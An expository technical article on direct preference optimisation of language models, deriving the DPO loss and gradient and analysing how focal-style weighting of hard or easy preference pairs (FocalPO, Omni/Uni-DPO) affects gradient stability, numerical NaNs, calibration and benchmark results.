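# Hard-example weighting and gradient instability in direct preference optimisation of language models

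## Preference pairs, the DPO loss and its gradient

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced it as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a reward model, a separate network that scores responses, on human comparisons. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. DPO replaces both steps with one loss, which developers minimise by ordinary gradient descent on a fixed dataset.

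By 2026 DPO had a supporting role. In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF and post-training, Lambert names Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nemotron 3, all released in 2025, among the models whose developers used DPO or a closely related method. He thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one, because most large laboratories have the engineering resources for methods with higher peak performance.

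Researchers disagree about whether training should concentrate on comparisons that are harder to learn. Plain DPO already gives these comparisons more weight through its gradient.

### From preferences to a loss

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. In the summarisation data that Rafailov and colleagues used, the prompt is a Reddit post and the responses are two summaries of it. The label may come from a person, a reward model or, as in most recent datasets, another strong language model.

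A language model generates text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The log-probability of a whole response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a response of a few hundred tokens can easily have a log-probability of −200. All logarithms here are natural.

To turn labels into something a model can learn from, DPO borrows the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that people prefer the first of two responses with probability

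P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference in reward matters. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88.

RLHF looks for the policy π, the model in training, that maximises

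E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the starting model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses sampled from the policy. It grows as the policy moves away from the reference, and the constant β sets how strongly the objective penalises this. Rafailov and colleagues derive a loss on preference pairs from this objective in four steps.

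1. The objective has an exact solution, π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). The best policy is the reference policy with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one.
2. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π_opt(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).
3. Putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula removes Z(x), which is the same for both responses and cancels in the difference. The cancellation is what makes the method practical, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible response.
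4. Replacing π_opt with the policy in training, and maximising the likelihood of the labels in the dataset, gives the DPO loss.

For a pair with chosen response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, the loss is

L = −log σ(βΔ), with Δ = log[π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − log[π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)]

The log-ratio gap Δ is how much more the policy has raised the log-probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one, both measured relative to the reference model. The margin is m = βΔ, and p = σ(m) is the probability that the policy, treated as a reward model, assigns to the labelled preference. The loss is then −log p. A pair with a negative margin has p below 0.5 and counts as misranked.

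The loss keeps falling as the margin grows and has no minimum at any finite margin. A single label shows which response is better but not by how much, so it sets no target for the margin. The margin's growth slows as the loss flattens, which happens at a smaller log-ratio gap when β is larger. Reaching p = 0.9 takes a margin of 2.2, which means a log-ratio gap of 4.4 at β = 0.5, of 22 at β = 0.1 and of 220 at β = 0.01. A larger β therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues use 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, while Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) use 0.01 for the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral in *FocalPO*, a variant of DPO modelled on the focal loss of computer vision.

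### The gradient and its three factors

The gradient of the loss is the list of its derivatives with respect to every parameter of the model, and gradient descent moves the parameters against it. For DPO the chain rule needs two links. The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −(1 − σ(m)), or −(1 − p). The margin, in turn, depends on the parameters only through the policy's own log-probabilities, because the reference policy stays frozen. Together these give

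∇L = −β · (1 − p) · [∇log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇log π(y⁻ | x)]

The bracket determines the gradient's direction, and a step against the gradient raises the chosen response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. β is the same for every pair, but the middle factor, the pair coefficient 1 − p, depends on how well the policy already ranks the pair.

| Margin m | p | Loss | Pair coefficient 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
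| −4.60 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| −2.20 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 4.60 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A pair at p = 0.1 has nine times the coefficient of a pair at p = 0.9, so plain DPO weights hard pairs more heavily even without an added weighting scheme. Most of this extra relative weight comes from the coefficients of easy pairs shrinking, because the coefficient can fall towards zero but can never exceed 1, which is only twice its value at a margin of zero.

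Rafailov and colleagues argue that this weighting matters because a naive version without the coefficient can make the model degenerate. Their baseline, which only raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, produced long strings of the repeated word "when" on summarisation prompts. This is good evidence for a coefficient that fades as the margin grows, because without one the push on the rejected response never weakens. It is much weaker evidence for giving misranked pairs more weight, because the baseline removes both features at once and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

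The gradient norm is the length of the gradient vector: the square root of the sum of its squared entries, over all parameters. For one pair it is the product

‖∇L‖ = β · (1 − p) · ‖∇log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇log π(y⁻ | x)‖

Two pairs with the same p can therefore have very different gradient norms, because the last factor depends on the responses and on the state of the network. If one pair's gradient norm grows to more than double its value at zero margin, the coefficient cannot be the only cause.

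The optimiser averages the gradients of a batch of pairs, and the norm in a training log is usually the norm of that average, so it depends on the gradients' directions as well as their lengths. If the gradients in a batch of 64 pairs, the size Rafailov and colleagues use, have equal length, their average has that same length when they all point the same way and one eighth of it when they are mutually perpendicular. A gradient spike is a step on which the norm far exceeds its recent typical value. It can happen because the individual gradients grew, became more aligned, or both.

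### One pair, worked through

In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, with DPO on a dataset of dialogues. Relative to the reference policy, log-probability fell by 11.90 for chosen responses and by 26.35 for rejected ones. Suppose a single pair showed these changes, and the reference policy had given the chosen response a log-probability of −180.00 and the rejected one −170.00 (two values invented for illustration).

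- The policy's log-probabilities are now −191.90 for the chosen response and −196.35 for the rejected one.
- The log-ratio gap is Δ = (−191.90 + 180.00) − (−196.35 + 170.00) = −11.90 + 26.35 = 14.45.
- With β = 0.1, the margin is m = 1.445 and p = σ(1.445) = 0.809.
- The loss is −log 0.809 = 0.212, and the pair coefficient is 0.191.

If the labels were swapped, the margin would be −1.445, the loss 1.657 and the coefficient 0.809. With the original labels and β = 0.01, the same gap of 14.45 gives p = 0.536 and a coefficient of 0.464, so the pair would still count as barely learned. Whether a pair is "hard" by this measure therefore depends on β as well as on the pair.

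The example also shows that the loss can fall while the chosen response becomes less probable. Here, the chosen response is about 147,000 times (e^11.90) less probable than it was under the reference. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, so training can widen the margin by making both responses less probable, provided the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor.

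Rafailov and colleagues start the policy and the reference from the same fine-tuned model, so at the first training step both log-ratios are zero for every pair. Every margin is then 0, every p is 0.5, every loss is 0.693 and every coefficient is 0.5. This is true even in the example, where the starting model gave the rejected response a higher log-probability by 10, because the margin measures only the change since training began. Any weight that depends only on p is therefore the same for all pairs at first, and differs between pairs only once training gives them different margins.

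### Three measures of difficulty

The most direct measure of difficulty is the current margin, or equivalently p. It requires no extra computation because the loss already uses it, and it changes at every training step. Below, a hard pair is one with low p under the current policy, unless another measure is named.

The current margin is zero for every pair at the start, so it cannot be used to sort a dataset before training. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) instead compute margins by comparing another model, which has already gone through preference training, with its own earlier checkpoint. They then train a different model on the pairs with the smallest margins. They argue that the pair coefficient peaks at a margin of zero, where the model is least certain. This is true only if misranked pairs are excluded, because in their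 own formulas the coefficient rises towards 1 as the margin becomes more negative. They sort by signed margin, so they select misranked pairs, where the model is wrong rather than uncertain, before near-ties. They also do not account for the last factor of the gradient norm, which may be small when two responses are nearly identical.

A second measure, the reward gap, is the difference between the scores that a separate reward model or judge gives the two responses. By this measure, a pair is hard when the gap is small, meaning that the chosen response is only slightly better. The gap does not change during training or depend on which model is being trained.

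Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measure difficulty by the order in which a model learns the pairs. They define a pair's learned step as the earliest training step after which its margin stays above 0.4 (p of about 0.6), and they compute it only on pairs held out from training. They followed 300 such pairs through 40 runs, training each of four models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters on ten different subsets. The order was very consistent across runs, so difficulty in this sense is not just a result of data order or random seed.

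Finding the learned step requires evaluating the model after every update, which takes too much compute for a whole dataset, so Gao and colleagues use a proxy. They split the training data in half, train a model on each half, compute the DPO loss of every pair under the model that did not train on it, and average over three random splits. The correlation between this validation loss and the learned step was between 0.92 and 0.93 for all four models. The proxy is a function of a margin, taken from a finished model rather than the current one, so it is more similar to the first measure than to the reward gap.

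Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, found the same divide on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset with AI-generated labels. Margins from a 1-billion-parameter model and a 3-billion-parameter model correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with reward gaps, and some pairs with high positive margins had strongly negative reward gaps.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, give an example of a pair that is easy by reward gap but extremely hard by the policy's margin. The reward model scored the chosen response 6.2 points above the rejected one, but the policy's margin was −5.5, which gives p = 0.004, a loss of 5.5 and a pair coefficient of 0.996, almost the maximum. The reward model was wrong, and the rejected response was the correct answer. Plain DPO would give this pair nearly ten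 times the coefficient of a pair at p = 0.9, and would train the model towards the wrong answer.

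## The focal factor applied to the preference loss

Plain DPO gives a pair at p = 0.1 nine times the coefficient of a pair at p = 0.9. Developers can strengthen or weaken this emphasis on hard pairs by multiplying each pair's loss by a function of p, known as a focal factor. The idea comes from focal loss, which computer-vision researchers devised for a problem that preference data do not obviously share.

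### Focal loss in object detection

An object detector draws boxes around the objects in an image and labels each object. In *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017) studied detectors that classify about 100,000 candidate boxes per image in a single pass. Nearly all of these boxes contain only background, sometimes with only one object box for every 1,000 background boxes.

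The standard loss for such a classifier is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. Easy background boxes each add very little to this loss, but there are so many that their combined loss can exceed that of the object boxes. For example, in a hypothetical image with 100,000 background boxes at p = 0.99 and 100 object boxes at p = 0.1, each background box has a loss of 0.01 and each object box a loss of 2.3, but the background accounts for 81% of the total.

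Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the right answer:

FL = −(1 − p)^γ · log p

The focusing exponent γ sets how quickly the factor shrinks, and at γ = 0 the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. At γ = 2 the factor is 0.81 for a box at p = 0.1 and 0.0001 for one at p = 0.99. In the invented image, the background's share of the loss falls from 81% to about 0.05%.

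Lin and colleagues tested their detector on COCO, a standard image benchmark, and measured average precision, a score out of 100. The detector scored 31.1 with a cross-entropy loss that only rebalanced the two classes. With focal loss, it scored 34.0 at γ = 2 but 32.2 at γ = 5. With a larger network, focal loss scored 36.0, while the best result for online hard example mining, which trains on the highest-loss boxes and discards the rest, was 32.8.

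In a trained detector, raising γ barely changed how the loss was distributed among the object boxes, but it concentrated the background's loss on a small fraction of hard boxes. This suggests that focal loss helped mainly by down-weighting the huge number of easy background examples.

Preference data have no background class. Each pair is a comparison that someone chose to collect, and at the start of DPO training the policy's margin is the same for every pair, so none counts as easier than another. A robust loss gives less weight to examples with large errors, in case they are outliers, and Lin and colleagues note that focal loss does the opposite. Focusing on hard examples is safer with labels that record whether a box contains a dog than with labels that record which of two summaries someone preferred.

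### Deriving the coefficient

The DPO loss is also −log p, with p = σ(m), so the factor carries over directly:

L = −(1 − p)^γ · log p

*Omni-DPO* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) modifies this loss. The pair coefficient, which is the size of the loss's derivative with respect to the margin, depends on whether the gradient flows through the factor.

If it does, the product rule gives two terms. The derivative of p with respect to m is p(1 − p), so

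dL/dm = −(1 − p)^γ · (1 − p) + γ(1 − p)^(γ−1) · p(1 − p) · log p

Since log p is negative, both terms have the same sign, and the coefficient is

(1 − p)^γ · [(1 − p) + γp|log p|]

Lin and colleagues give the same derivative for detection, and Peng and colleagues give it for DPO. The extra term γp|log p| appears because raising p now reduces the focal factor as well as −log p.

If the developer detaches the factor, so that the training code treats it as a constant, only the first term remains and the coefficient is

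(1 − p)^(γ+1)

The two versions have nearly equal coefficients on very hard pairs. On very easy pairs, |log p| is close to 1 − p, so the differentiated coefficient is about γ + 1 times the detached one. Detaching therefore suppresses easy pairs more at the same γ.

Liu and colleagues wanted to favour pairs that the model already ranks correctly, so in FocalPO they use the factor p^γ. With L = −p^γ · log p, the same steps give the coefficient

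p^γ · (1 − p) · (1 + γ log p)

when the gradient flows through the factor, and p^γ(1 − p) when it does not. Here the two effects of raising p oppose each other, because it reduces −log p but increases the factor. The term γ log p is negative for this reason.

The table gives these coefficients at three values of p, with the ratio of the hardest to the easiest in the last column.

| Factor | Gradient through factor? | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | Hard-to-easy ratio |
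|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain DPO) | – | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 9 |
| (1 − p)^γ, γ = 1 | yes | 1.017 | 0.423 | 0.0195 | 52 |
| (1 − p)^γ, γ = 2 | yes | 1.102 | 0.298 | 0.0029 | 380 |
| (1 − p)^γ, γ = 2 | no | 0.729 | 0.125 | 0.0010 | 729 |
| p^γ, γ = 0.05 | yes | 0.710 | 0.466 | 0.0990 | 7.2 |
| p^γ, γ = 0.05 | no | 0.802 | 0.483 | 0.0995 | 8.1 |
| p^γ, γ = 1 | yes | −0.117 | 0.077 | 0.081 | sign reversed |

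The hard factor at γ = 2 changes DPO far more than FocalPO's factor does at γ = 0.05, the value Liu and colleagues use. At γ = 0.05, the coefficient of the hard pair (p = 0.1) is still about seven times that of the easy pair (p = 0.9), so FocalPO reduces DPO's emphasis on hard pairs without reversing it. The two coefficients become equal only when γ reaches about 0.34.

In Liu and colleagues' formula, the FocalPO coefficient peaks at a margin of about −2.2, where p is roughly 0.10 and the pair is clearly misranked, although they describe it as a bell-shaped curve that is highest at margins close to zero. The coefficient falls as pairs get harder only when the margin is below about −2.2.

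### The effect of β and the start of training

Since every pair starts at p = 0.5, the focal factor at first only rescales the gradient. With γ = 2 and a detached factor, every coefficient is 0.125 instead of 0.5. This is equivalent to dividing the learning rate by four, but optimisers such as Adam largely cancel the effect because they rescale updates by the recent size of the gradient.

How strongly the factor discriminates later depends on β. Two pairs with opposite margins, m and −m, show this most simply. The ratio of the harder pair's coefficient to the easier one's is e^m in plain DPO and e^((γ+1)m) with the detached hard factor. For log-ratio gaps of 14.45 and −14.45, the size of gap in the earlier worked example, the ratios are:

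| β | p of the two pairs | Plain DPO | Detached hard factor, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 and 0.19 | 4.2 | 76 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 and 0.46 | 1.16 | 1.54 |

A value of γ that has a drastic effect at β = 0.1 can therefore have almost no effect at β = 0.01. Liu and colleagues used β = 0.01 for Mistral, and at that setting most pairs may stay in the range where FocalPO and plain DPO have similar coefficients.

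### The coefficient stays bounded

The focal factor multiplies each pair's loss by at most 1. With a detached factor, the gradient coefficient is therefore always smaller than plain DPO's, even for hard pairs. When the gradient flows through the factor, the coefficient can exceed plain DPO's, but only slightly.

*Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) expresses the focal gradient as the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

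g(p, γ) = (1 − p)^γ − γp(1 − p)^(γ−1) · log p

This multiplier approaches 1 as p approaches 0. As p increases, it rises a little and then falls to 0 at p = 1. At γ = 2 it peaks at about 1.22. The pair coefficient, which is (1 − p) times g, peaks at 1.13, near p = 0.06. Even at γ = 5, the largest value in Lin and colleagues' experiments, the coefficient never exceeds 1.32.

Peng and colleagues nevertheless found that gradient norms were unstable when they applied the factor directly to the DPO loss. They attribute this to measuring the margin against the reference policy, which pushes the policy to increase the margin even on pairs that the reference already ranks well. Plain DPO also measures the margin this way, so this cannot fully explain an instability that appears with the focal factor. The coefficient also cannot be causing the instability by growing without limit, because it is bounded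 unless the training code rescales the weights over a batch.

The bound still allows larger relative swings. In plain DPO, a pair's coefficient can at most double from its starting value. With the detached factor at γ = 2, it starts at 0.125 and can grow eightfold, while the coefficients of easy pairs fall almost to zero. A batch with several badly misranked pairs can then stand out more from the batches around it.

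### When the easy factor reverses the gradient

The gradient coefficient with the factor p^γ contains the term 1 + γ log p, which turns negative when p falls below e^(−1/γ). Below this threshold, a gradient step worsens the ranking of a misranked pair.

The loss −p^γ · log p is zero at p = 1, but it also approaches zero as p approaches 0, because p^γ shrinks faster than the logarithm grows. It peaks at p = e^(−1/γ). Below the peak, reducing p lowers the loss, so training can push a pair further in the wrong direction, which also shrinks the pair's weight.

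| γ | p below which the gradient reverses | Margin at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.000000002 | −20 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | −1.9 |
| 1 | 0.37 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.61 | +0.4 |

At γ = 0.05 the reversal is harmless in practice, since at β = 0.01 it occurs only when the log-ratio gap is below −2,000. At γ = 1 it affects any pair that is even moderately misranked. Once γ exceeds 1.44 (1/log 2), the threshold is above 0.5, so training starts by pushing every pair in the wrong direction. Anyone using a larger exponent in FocalPO should detach the factor, because the gradient weight is then p^γ(1 − p), which is never negative. The hard-example factor (1 − p)^γ never reverses the gradient, whether or not it is detached.

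### Why the inverse factor can produce NaN

Liu and colleagues first reversed focal loss by making its exponent negative, which gives the factor (1 − p)^(−γ). They report that the gradient then often became NaN ("not a number", the value a computer returns for an undefined operation such as zero times infinity). They replaced the factor with p^γ, which they describe as an approximation.

As p approaches 1, (1 − p)^(−γ) grows without limit, while p^γ approaches 1. But for two pairs with opposite margins, the ratio of their weights is the same under either factor. At γ = 0.05, each factor is about 1.12 times as large at p = 0.9 as at p = 0.1.

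An infinite factor need not mean an infinite gradient. The coefficient for the inverse factor is

(1 − p)^(−γ) · [(1 − p) − γp|log p|]

Near p = 1, the coefficient is approximately (1 − γ)(1 − p)^(1−γ), which goes to zero for any γ below 1 because the loss flattens faster than the factor grows. For example, at a margin of 20 and γ = 0.05, the factor is 2.7 and the coefficient is about 5 × 10⁻⁹.

Rounding can still make this calculation fail. In 32-bit arithmetic, the largest number below 1 is about 0.99999994, so p rounds to exactly 1 once the margin exceeds roughly 17. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language-model training, this happens at a margin of about 6. The code then computes 1 − p as 0 and raises it to a negative power, which gives infinity. Multiplying this by log p, which is 0, gives NaN. The backward pass, which computes the gradient, evaluates the same product. One such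 pair is enough to ruin a run, since the batch average also becomes NaN and the optimiser writes it into the parameters.

This is a likely cause of the failure, though Liu and colleagues do not identify one. At β = 0.01, even a margin of 6 needs a log-ratio gap of about 600, so rounding is a more convincing explanation if their code computed the factor in low precision. An exponent above 1 could also have caused the failure, because the true gradient then diverges.

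The code can avoid the rounding problem by using the identity 1 − p = σ(−m) to calculate the factor as exp(−γ · log σ(−m)), with a library function that computes log σ directly from the margin. At a margin of 20, this gives the correct value of 2.7. Lin and colleagues similarly combined the sigmoid and the loss in one operation in their detector for numerical stability.

### Noisy labels move the optimum

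In the cases discussed so far, the focal factor only changes how much each pair contributes to the gradient. When annotators disagree, it also changes the solution that training converges to.

Suppose a fraction q of annotators prefer response A to response B, and the dataset contains this comparison many times with labels in that proportion. Let p be the probability the policy gives to A being better. Copies labelled A push the margin up, and copies labelled B push it down. For the copies labelled B, the policy's probability for the label is 1 − p, so their coefficient in plain DPO is p. Training settles where the two pushes balance:

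q(1 − p) = (1 − q)p, which gives p = q

Plain DPO therefore reproduces the annotators' level of agreement. With the detached hard factor, the balance is

q(1 − p)^(γ+1) = (1 − q)p^(γ+1)

Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

m = log[q/(1 − q)] / (γ + 1)

The factor divides the optimal margin by γ + 1. If 80% of annotators prefer A, plain DPO settles at a margin of 1.39 and p = 0.80, whereas at γ = 2 the margin is 0.46 and p is 0.61. This happens because once the policy favours the majority's choice, the minority's labels become the hard pairs, and the factor gives them more weight.

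If the gradient flows through the factor, the balance has no such simple formula, but solving numerically for the same case gives p = 0.63. *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues, 2020) proves the general result for this version. Minimising focal loss still identifies the most probable class, so the policy would still rank A above B. But for any γ above 0 the loss is not "strictly proper", meaning that its minimum is generally not at the true probabilities. Whenever the model's top probability is between 0.5 and 1, it is too low, and with only two options this covers every case except a tie or complete certainty.

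The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) quotes an inequality that gives some intuition for how γ affects confidence. Focal loss is at least as large as the divergence between the labels and the predictions, plus a constant, minus γ times the entropy of the predictions. Entropy is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly, so a larger γ favours less confident predictions.

In image classification this can be an advantage, because deep networks tend to be overconfident. Charoenphakdee and colleagues also derive a formula that converts a trained classifier's confidence back into the true probability. The formula is less useful for DPO, where p is only a by-product. The policy's response probabilities encode the smaller margin, so correcting p after training does not change the text the policy generates.

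The shift also complicates experiments. Because m = βΔ, dividing the optimal margin by γ + 1 has the same effect on the optimal log-ratio gap as multiplying β by γ + 1. A detached factor with γ = 2 and β = 0.1 thus has the same optimum as plain DPO with β = 0.3. Adding the factor without adjusting β changes both the emphasis on hard pairs and the pull towards the reference policy. A fair comparison would tune β separately for each loss.

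An appendix experiment by Lin and colleagues gives another reason to do this. They test an alternative loss, −log σ(γx + b)/γ, where x corresponds to the margin and b is a constant shift. With γ = 4 and no shift, it scored 33.9, almost the same as focal loss at 34.0. In DPO, this version would be the ordinary loss with β four times as large, divided by four. At least in detection, steepening the sigmoid helped about as much as adding a focal factor, and raising β already steepens it in DPO.

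FocalPO's factor moves the optimum the other way. If p^γ is detached and γ is below 1, the optimal margin is log[q/(1 − q)] / (1 − γ), so the policy becomes more confident than the annotators. At γ = 0.05, p settles only slightly higher, at 0.81 instead of 0.80, or at 0.82 if the gradient flows through the factor. Liu and colleagues argue from an upper bound on the loss, which includes an entropy term, that FocalPO produces smoother preference probabilities. But an upper bound does not determine where the minimum lies, and in this example the minimum moves towards greater confidence.

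These calculations assume that the same comparison appears with conflicting labels. In many datasets each pair appears once, with one label, and a model that can memorise every pair could keep widening the margins under plain DPO or the hard factor. The optimum matters to the extent that the model treats similar pairs alike, so that disagreement between their labels limits the margins.

### Symmetric weights leave the optimum alone

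A theorem in *Soft Preference Optimization* (2024) seems to contradict this shift. The paper introduces SPO, a method related to DPO, and shows that weighting the pairs does not change where training converges, even if the weights depend on the current policy.

The theorem requires a symmetric weight, one that is positive and stays the same if the chosen and rejected responses swap places. Call this weight w. In the example above, every copy of the comparison then has the same weight, whichever label it carries, and the balance becomes

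w · q(1 − p) = w · (1 − q)p

The weight cancels, leaving p = q as in plain DPO. The focal factor does not cancel because swapping the labels turns (1 − p)^γ into p^γ.

A symmetric weight can depend on the length of the responses, the size of the reward gap, or how close p is to 0.5, as p(1 − p) does. But it cannot give a pair more weight for being misranked, because swapping the labels makes the pair correctly ranked and leaves the weight unchanged. Any detached weight that depends on p and changes when a misranked pair's labels are swapped will shift the optimum for at least some levels of disagreement.

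The theorem has several other conditions:

- The labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the dataset is effectively unlimited.
- Every possible pair of responses has some chance of appearing in the data.
- The model is tabular, meaning that it stores a separate probability for each response to each prompt.
- The weight is detached.

The proof also concerns SPO's preference loss, which compares the policy's probabilities for the two responses without a reference policy. The cancellation above works for DPO too, but the theorem's guarantee that training reaches the optimum from any starting point does not automatically carry over.

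The tabular condition does not hold for a real language model, because all prompts share the same parameters. Improving one pair can worsen another, so even symmetric weights influence which pairs the model fits best. In *Soft Preference Optimization*, a symmetric weight that favours pairs of more probable responses raised the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model against its starting point from 60.8% to 61.6%. That difference is small for a benchmark with 805 prompts. In the same paper, a similar weighting brought no improvement for a smaller model trained on ranked lists of responses.

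## Published focal-style methods and their results

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Uni-DPO*, use focal-style weights to emphasise pairs that the policy ranks poorly, while Liu and colleagues use them to emphasise pairs that it already ranks correctly. Both groups report better scores than plain DPO.

Most of these scores come from two benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions, and a judge model compares each answer with GPT-4 Turbo's. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's tendency to prefer longer answers. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, which are more difficult, and compares answers with those of an older version of GPT-4. Besides DPO, the usual baseline is SimPO, a variant that drops the reference policy and divides each response's log-probability by its length.

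On these benchmarks, a win rate near 50% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and a win rate near 35% on 500 prompts has a standard error of about 2.1 points. Models that answer the same prompts share part of this error, but a one-point gap from a single training run could still be chance.

### Uni-DPO: quality and performance together

Peng and colleagues released Omni-DPO in June 2025 and had renamed it Uni-DPO by February 2026. The mathematics and chat scores in the main ablation are the same under both names.

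The method uses the reward gap and the policy's own ranking at once, because the two often disagree. A pair with a large reward gap may already be well learned, and Peng and colleagues report overfitting when training keeps emphasising such pairs. They want the largest weights on pairs that have a clearly better chosen response but that the policy still ranks poorly. The loss is

L = −w_qual · w_perf · log σ(m) + λ · L_NLL

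where m is the usual DPO margin and the two weights are

w_qual = σ(η(S⁺ − S⁻))

w_perf = [1 − σ(u − τ)]^γ, with u = β · [log π(y⁺ | x)/|y⁺| − log π(y⁻ | x)/|y⁻|]

S⁺ and S⁻ are the scores a judge or reward model gives to the chosen and rejected responses, and |y| is a response's length in tokens. The constant η sets the scale of the reward gap, and the constant τ sets the margin the policy should reach.

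Peng and colleagues list the quality weight, w_qual, as fixed at 0.7. This is presumably the value of η, since a weight that was constant across pairs would do nothing. With η = 0.7, the weight is 0.50 for a reward gap of zero, 0.67 for a gap of 1 and 0.89 for a gap of 3. At this setting it only halves the influence of ambiguous pairs, although Peng and colleagues describe it as filtering them out.

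If the labels and the scores come from different sources, the quality weight also shifts the optimum. Suppose a fraction q of annotators prefer response A, and the scorer rates A higher than B by s points. Adding only the quality weight to plain DPO, the balance between the two labels becomes

σ(ηs) · q(1 − p) = σ(−ηs) · (1 − q)p, which gives m = log[q/(1 − q)] + ηs

The policy therefore combines the annotators' preferences with the scorer's scores. With q = 0.8, s = 1 and η = 0.7, the optimal margin rises from 1.39 to 2.09 and p from 0.80 to 0.89. When the labels also come from these scores, the two cannot conflict, so this case does not arise.

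Peng and colleagues saw unstable gradient norms with the direct focal factor, (1 − p)^γ, and replaced it with the **performance weight**. They attribute the instability to the comparison with the reference policy, so they divided each log-probability by the response's length and replaced the reference policy's gap, which differs from pair to pair, with a single threshold, τ. The weight therefore depends on how the policy currently ranks the two responses, whereas p depends on how far that ranking has moved since training began.

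This makes a difference from the first step, when every pair has p = 0.5 and therefore the same direct factor. The table uses γ = 3 and τ = 0.8 from the experiments of Peng and colleagues, with β = 2.5 and log-probabilities invented for illustration.

| Average log-probability per token, chosen and rejected | u | Direct focal factor | w_perf |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 and −1.4 | +1.0 | 0.125 | 0.09 |
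| −1.2 and −1.2 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.33 |
| −1.4 and −1.0 | −1.0 | 0.125 | 0.63 |

A pair that the starting model ranks badly gets about seven times the weight of one it ranks well. Among pairs whose chosen response has the higher score, the quality weight varies by at most a factor of two, so the performance weight will often have the larger effect on the product.

The log σ(m) term in the loss still uses the margin against the reference policy, so the change removes the reference only from the weight. Peng and colleagues plot gradient norms for the two focal versions but not for plain DPO, so the plot cannot show whether the direct factor made DPO less stable. It also cannot show whether the length division or the fixed threshold did more to steady training.

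The extra likelihood term, L_NLL = −log π(y⁺ | x)/|y⁺|, counters DPO's tendency to make chosen responses less probable. It applies only when the policy gives the chosen response a lower probability than the reference model does and that response scores at least 3.2. Its coefficient λ is 0.001.

### Uni-DPO's results

Peng and colleagues matched SimPO's training configurations and trained every method on the same data. The table shows the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, followed by the win rate on Arena-Hard.

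| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | Uni-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B Base | 15.5 / 15.9 | 19.4 / 23.4 | 23.8 / 23.9 |
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 43.7 / 32.6 | 44.7 / 33.8 | 47.2 / 37.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B IT | – | 53.2 / 59.1 | 54.7 / 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | – | 20.9 / 39.5 | 25.8 / 43.5 |

Uni-DPO scores highest in every row, although it leads SimPO by only half a point on Arena-Hard for the Llama base model. Peng and colleagues emphasise that Gemma's score of 67.1 with Uni-DPO is higher than the 60.4 of Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024. The same Gemma model already scored 59.1 with SimPO.

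The advantage is less consistent on the other two benchmarks. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, Uni-DPO's strict accuracy with the Llama base model was 38.1, against 40.5 for both DPO and SimPO. On SedarEval, which grades answers with rubrics, Uni-DPO scored 57.5 with Gemma, slightly below SimPO's 57.7.

Peng and colleagues state that performance rises steadily with better preference data, but their results are mixed. With labels from a stronger source, the Llama base model's Arena-Hard score rose from 23.9 to 30.7, while its length-controlled win rate fell from 23.8 to 22.8. The instruction-tuned Llama model's Arena-Hard score also rose while its length-controlled win rate fell.

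For mathematics, they trained two Qwen2.5-Math base models on 20,000 problems and averaged accuracy over eight benchmarks.

| Model size | Untrained baseline | DPO | SimPO | Uni-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 41.2 | 42.1 | 45.7 | 49.5 |
| 7 billion parameters | 39.1 | 51.6 | 53.7 | 56.8 |

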